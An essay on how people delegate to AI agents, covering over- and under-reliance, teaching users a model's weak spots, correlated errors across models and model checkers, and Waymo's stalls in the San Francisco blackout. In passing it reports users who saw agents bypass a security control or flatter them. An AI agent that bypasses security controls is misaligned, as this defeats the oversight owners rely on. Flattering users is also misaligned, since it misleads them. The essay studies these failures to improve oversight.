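Well before chatbots, psychologists worried mainly that people would use machines too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported what they called algorithm aversion: people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. According to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), participants saw different combinations of human and algorithmic advice and then bet on one or the other.

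Other experiments found that people preferred an algorithm's advice. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could explain both results, because it makes people too optimistic after an algorithm succeeds at a hard task and too pessimistic after it fails at an easy one.

Recent work is more often about over-reliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. Expertise helped a little, but tutors who saw a wrong AI suggestion without an explanation were still wrong 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Some would have been wrong anyway, but participants who saw no suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

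Whether delegating too little is worse than delegating too much depends on the stakes. Suppose a user withholds a task that her agent would get right 95% of the time and delegates one that it would get right only 30% of the time. If a success gains 1 and a mistake loses 1, withholding the first task forgoes an expected gain of 0.90, and delegating the second leads to an expected loss of 0.40. If a mistake loses 9 instead, the forgone gain falls to 0.50 and the expected loss rises to 6.0, so delegating the second task is twelve times as harmful as withholding the first.

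People can misuse an agent even when they judge its accuracy correctly. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which compared easy and difficult versions of twelve kinds of task, found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple ones. Gans adds that an employee may delegate too much because she saves the effort while her employer bears the consequences of the errors. Workers can also rely on AI less for reasons that better knowledge of the agent wouldn't change. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), they accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when an HR evaluator could see how much they relied on them.

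### What experience teaches

Even experienced users can struggle to recall how agents fail until they see examples. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, researchers first asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 gave a specific failure of the sort under study, and together they named 14 of the 23 kinds. When the researchers later showed participants written examples, they found that the participants had experienced all 23 kinds between them.

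How often participants recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how often they had experienced it (rank correlation −0.06). The clearest case was excessive flattery and apology, which thirteen of the sixteen people asked about it had experienced but nobody had mentioned unprompted. The study asked for only one story, so it couldn't have drawn out everything people knew. Still, a manager who asks her staff where the agent goes wrong will get a poor sample of its failures, and would do better with a written log.

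Participants also reported more experience of the kinds of failure they considered easier to notice (correlation 0.46). Only 5 of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, perhaps because this is rare or because most people never find out. Reviewers miss many of an agent's errors, and even if users noticed every failure, they would learn slowly for the reasons in Gans's model.

Writing an agent's instructions doesn't make people much better at predicting its behavior. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted how a chatbot would behave under instructions they had written for it. They overestimated its desirable traits and underestimated its undesirable ones.

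### Teaching people where a model fails

Telling users about a model's weaknesses, instead of leaving them to discover these slowly, does not always improve their results. In a 2023 experiment by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, people answering multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5 were told where the model was weak, and they got no more answers right than before.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that this was the wrong thing to measure. A user who realises that the model will probably fail may still not know the answer herself. That realisation is what counts for delegation, because she can then find someone else to do the task. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again.

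Eighteen of the 20 improved. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points among participants without a graduate-level background in computer science, and by 11 among those with one. The average effect was large (0.88 standard deviations). But the lessons also misled people on some subjects:

| Subject | Failures foreseen before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
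| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants seem to have applied warnings to the wrong questions. The study was small, and its participants were doctoral students and their friends. Everyone saw the same questions twice, and no comparison group repeated them without being taught, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions again.

Better models may also have fewer failure patterns for users to learn. Stringham and colleagues looked for kinds of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%, so a user warned about it would still be unprepared for most of the model's errors. Lowering the threshold would add warnings that are more often false alarms, but that may be worth it in high-stakes work.

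General lessons about AI are a weaker substitute. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a model in training rated their own AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than a control group did, but that doesn't show they would delegate better. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), HR managers with high AI literacy were more likely to find explanations of a recruiting system's recommendations helpful, yet they understood the system less well.

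### Explanations and displayed confidence

A fluent explanation can make a bad answer more convincing instead of helping users catch it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw a different suggestion from an AI, and could then switch. When the AI was wrong and gave a written explanation, people without AI experience switched 73% of the time. Bar charts misled people with AI experience most often, at 59%.

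The same participants often rejected good advice. When their first choice was wrong and the AI was right, those with experience switched only 47% of the time and those without it 51%. Experience seems to have made people slightly more sceptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Explanations did make a difference in *AI Knows Best?*, where the gap in over-reliance between tutors and other people disappeared when the AI gave only its reasoning. The reasoning may have helped the less expert group, or it may have removed the tutors' advantage.

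Displaying a model's confidence helps users choose tasks only if that confidence distinguishes well between the tasks the model will get right and those it will get wrong. On the experiments in *SciPredict*, human experts' ratings predicted which answers models would get right better than the models' own ratings did. A chemist deciding whether to rely on one of those answers would have learned more by asking a colleague how predictable the experiment was than by checking the model's rating.

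*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests giving the public plain reports of how a model is likely to behave, because a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people. Such a report would address the mistake in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, since participants already knew roughly how good ChatGPT was overall but needed to know where it was likely to fail.

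## What changes when many copies share the same weaknesses

A bookkeeper who learns that her agent mishandles foreign invoices can process them herself. But thousands of other offices may use the same model, and it will probably mishandle their foreign invoices too. Human bookkeepers also have weaknesses, but not all the same ones. So an error rate that people accept in a profession may be too high for a model that takes over its work.

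### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose 1,000 offices each face one case of a rare type that 1% of workers would mishandle. If each office has its own worker and their mistakes are independent, about ten cases go wrong, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%. Suppose instead that all the offices use the same model, which has a 1% chance of mishandling this type of case. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no case goes wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

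Real groups of workers fall between these extremes. If n workers each fail with probability p, and any two workers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

For the 1,000 offices, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Expected mistakes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 63 |
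| 1 | 10 | 99 |

Harm often grows faster than the number of mistakes. A few specialists can repair ten botched cases in a day, but if 1,000 offices needed repairs at once, most would have to wait. If each mistake did the same harm regardless of how many others occurred, only the expected number of mistakes would matter.

The worst case is also more likely than 1% overall, because a model handles many rare types of case. If there are 100 such types, each with an independent 1% chance of being a weak spot, the model has a 63% chance of having at least one weak spot. A company that uses one model everywhere should expect some widespread failure, though it can't predict which type of case will cause it.

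### Different models make similar mistakes

Using models from several developers should reduce shared errors, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

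Some of this agreement can occur without a shared flaw in the models. Certain wrong answers are tempting, and people choose them too. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that on 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed. This was more than the 2.3% implied by the correlations between pairs of models. The share that every model failed was 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for science questions without multiple-choice options. Voting among the models cannot produce the right answer in these cases because none of them has it.

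A user may still notice that something is wrong if the models give different wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) counted only identical wrong answers. Four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems, though two of those six answers were actually correct but in an unexpected format. Failures on simple prompts also cluster across developers. Kelly and colleagues found one spatial puzzle that 15 of 18 models got wrong.

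Shared errors also make second opinions less useful to the people being judged. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With independent random rankings, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't a count of mistakes. In a different simulation, where each employer filled one post, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

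### When one model checks another

Companies often use a second model to check an agent's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Suppose an agent gets 10% of cases wrong, and a checker would get 5% of the same cases wrong. If the checker approves the agent's mistake whenever it would have made a mistake itself, the results are:

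| Correlation between errors | Cases where both are wrong | Agent's mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 78% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% | 50% |

The middle rows use average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured on open-weight models by reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The average was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Mixing families helped even less in their data than in this example. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs, and same-family pairs did slightly better when the verdicts were read a different way. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. The developers' names are therefore a poor guide, and a buyer should measure how often a particular pair fails together.

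Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula their nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

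Adding a second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software and documentation written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also doesn't show how well a model spots the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

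Changing the method of checking may reduce shared errors more than changing the model does, though the evidence is mixed. *Theoria* (2026) compared its structured method of checking reasoning with two models that judged whole solutions, and found that the method and the models failed on largely different problems, though there were only 15 such problems. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a different kind of automatic judge made mistakes in the same places as language models.

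### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants.

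*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's filing to the state regulator, reports that 829 Waymo cars in the affected area stopped for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times between noon and 11 p.m. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, but SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another got in the way of firefighters at the burning substation. City dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

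A simple example shows why the delays grew so quickly. Suppose 800 cars share 70 assistants, and each check takes a minute. If each car needs a check after every hour of driving, about 13 assistants are busy at a time and hardly any car waits. If each car needs one after every five minutes, the assistants can't keep up, and the average wait is more than five minutes per check. The waiting cars then block streets, even though each car's request for help is sensible on its own.

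Human drivers were stuck too, and most of that day's extra emergency calls had nothing to do with Waymo. Fortune also reports that Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, considers this a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That distinction is fair, but it made no difference to the ambulance. The cars stalled together because they followed the same rule and relied on the same source of help, whereas human drivers at a dark junction each decide for themselves.

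The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if the power cut had also taken down wireless networks, the cars couldn't have reached an assistant at all. Waymo's good crash record is weak evidence that the danger from stalled cars is small, because a stalled car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

### One repair for every copy

One advantage of shared weaknesses is that a developer can repair every copy at once. Three days after the power cut, Waymo announced updates that would give its cars information about outages so they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager said at a city hearing in March that the company could now instruct the whole fleet in a regional outage, so the cars wouldn't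 need to request help. Teaching 829 taxi drivers a new rule would take much longer, and some would forget it. But Waymo's statements don't show how well the cars would handle another outage.

Quick repair can even make the shared model the safer choice. Suppose the 1,000 rare cases arrive evenly over a year, and it takes a week to notice a failure and correct the model. If the model has the weakness, about 19 cases go wrong before the repair instead of 1,000. There is only a 1% chance that it has the weakness, so the expected number of mistakes is about 0.2. For independent workers the expected number is still ten, because correcting one doesn't help the others. But if all 1,000 cases arrive on the same afternoon, as the dark traffic lights did, the repair comes too late for all of them, and it also comes late if the mistakes take years to show.

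Repairs spread mistakes as easily as they spread corrections. Waymo's problem with school buses began with a software release.

Human professionals share errors too. If a medical guideline gives the wrong dose, thousands of conscientious doctors will prescribe it, and correcting their habits may take years. Until around 1990, many experts told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, a position that researchers later linked to a higher risk of cot death.

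Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters. That implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between their errors, well below the models'. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer most of the 100 human judges gave was counted as correct. If the errors of workers in the 1,000 offices were equally correlated, the standard deviation of their total number of mistakes would be around 30 instead of 3.

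Models may also have learnt some of their shared errors from people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that three older models' biases across five subjects resembled those that human forecasters showed before ChatGPT existed. The study also reports a correlation of 0.77 between the models' forecasting errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for people. These figures are hard to compare because the study measures error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast. By this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

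### What an acceptance rule should add

An error rate doesn't show how many cases an agent could get wrong before anyone stopped it. A company can estimate this by multiplying the agent's daily cases by the number of days a mistake takes to surface. If an agent handles 300 refunds a day and mistakes surface after a week, a new fault could make it get 2,100 refunds wrong. If staff can correct only 500, the company should limit the agent to about 70 a day or find mistakes sooner.

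Such limits need revising as use grows. Waymo says that it introduced its confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet and change as it expands.

Releasing a model or an update to a few offices first is an easy way to find shared faults, because a fault that affects every copy will show up in a small sample if a case that triggers it arises there. A small trial is unlikely to include a citywide emergency, though. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should demand some proof that driverless cars would handle an earthquake. SFMTA proposes exercises with the city's emergency services, which could test this without waiting for an earthquake.

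Using more than one system makes the worst case less likely but smaller failures more likely. Suppose half of the 1,000 offices switch to a second model that also has a 1% chance of the weakness, and the correlation between the two is 0.3. The chance that all 1,000 cases go wrong falls from 1% to 0.3%, while the chance that at least 500 go wrong rises from 1% to 1.7%. If the second model instead has a 3% chance of the weakness, the expected number of mistakes doubles from 10 to 20. Adding a second model is therefore worthwhile mainly where 1,000 mistakes would be much more than twice as bad as 500.

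Adding ordinary software to a group of agents may provide more variety than adding another language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents propose portfolios. It warns that a shared model could turn their apparent diversity into "a single hidden bet", and recommends mixing models and adding conventional programs whose behaviour doesn't depend on any of them.

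Each office gains most from the model that seems best for its own work, so it has little reason to pay for variety among models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that choices like these can leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would. A regulator or a large customer may therefore have to limit how much of a critical service depends on one model.

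Regulators and customers also need to hear about failures, because a mistake by a widely used model, unlike most mistakes by a single clerk, gives every other office that relies on the model reason to check its own cases. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo wouldn't say at a state conference in January how many of its cars had stalled. The company later released the totals but claimed confidentiality for the detailed records, so the city couldn't see where each car had stopped or for how long. Companies have some legitimate secrets, but the time and place of a stoppage on a public street are hardly among them.
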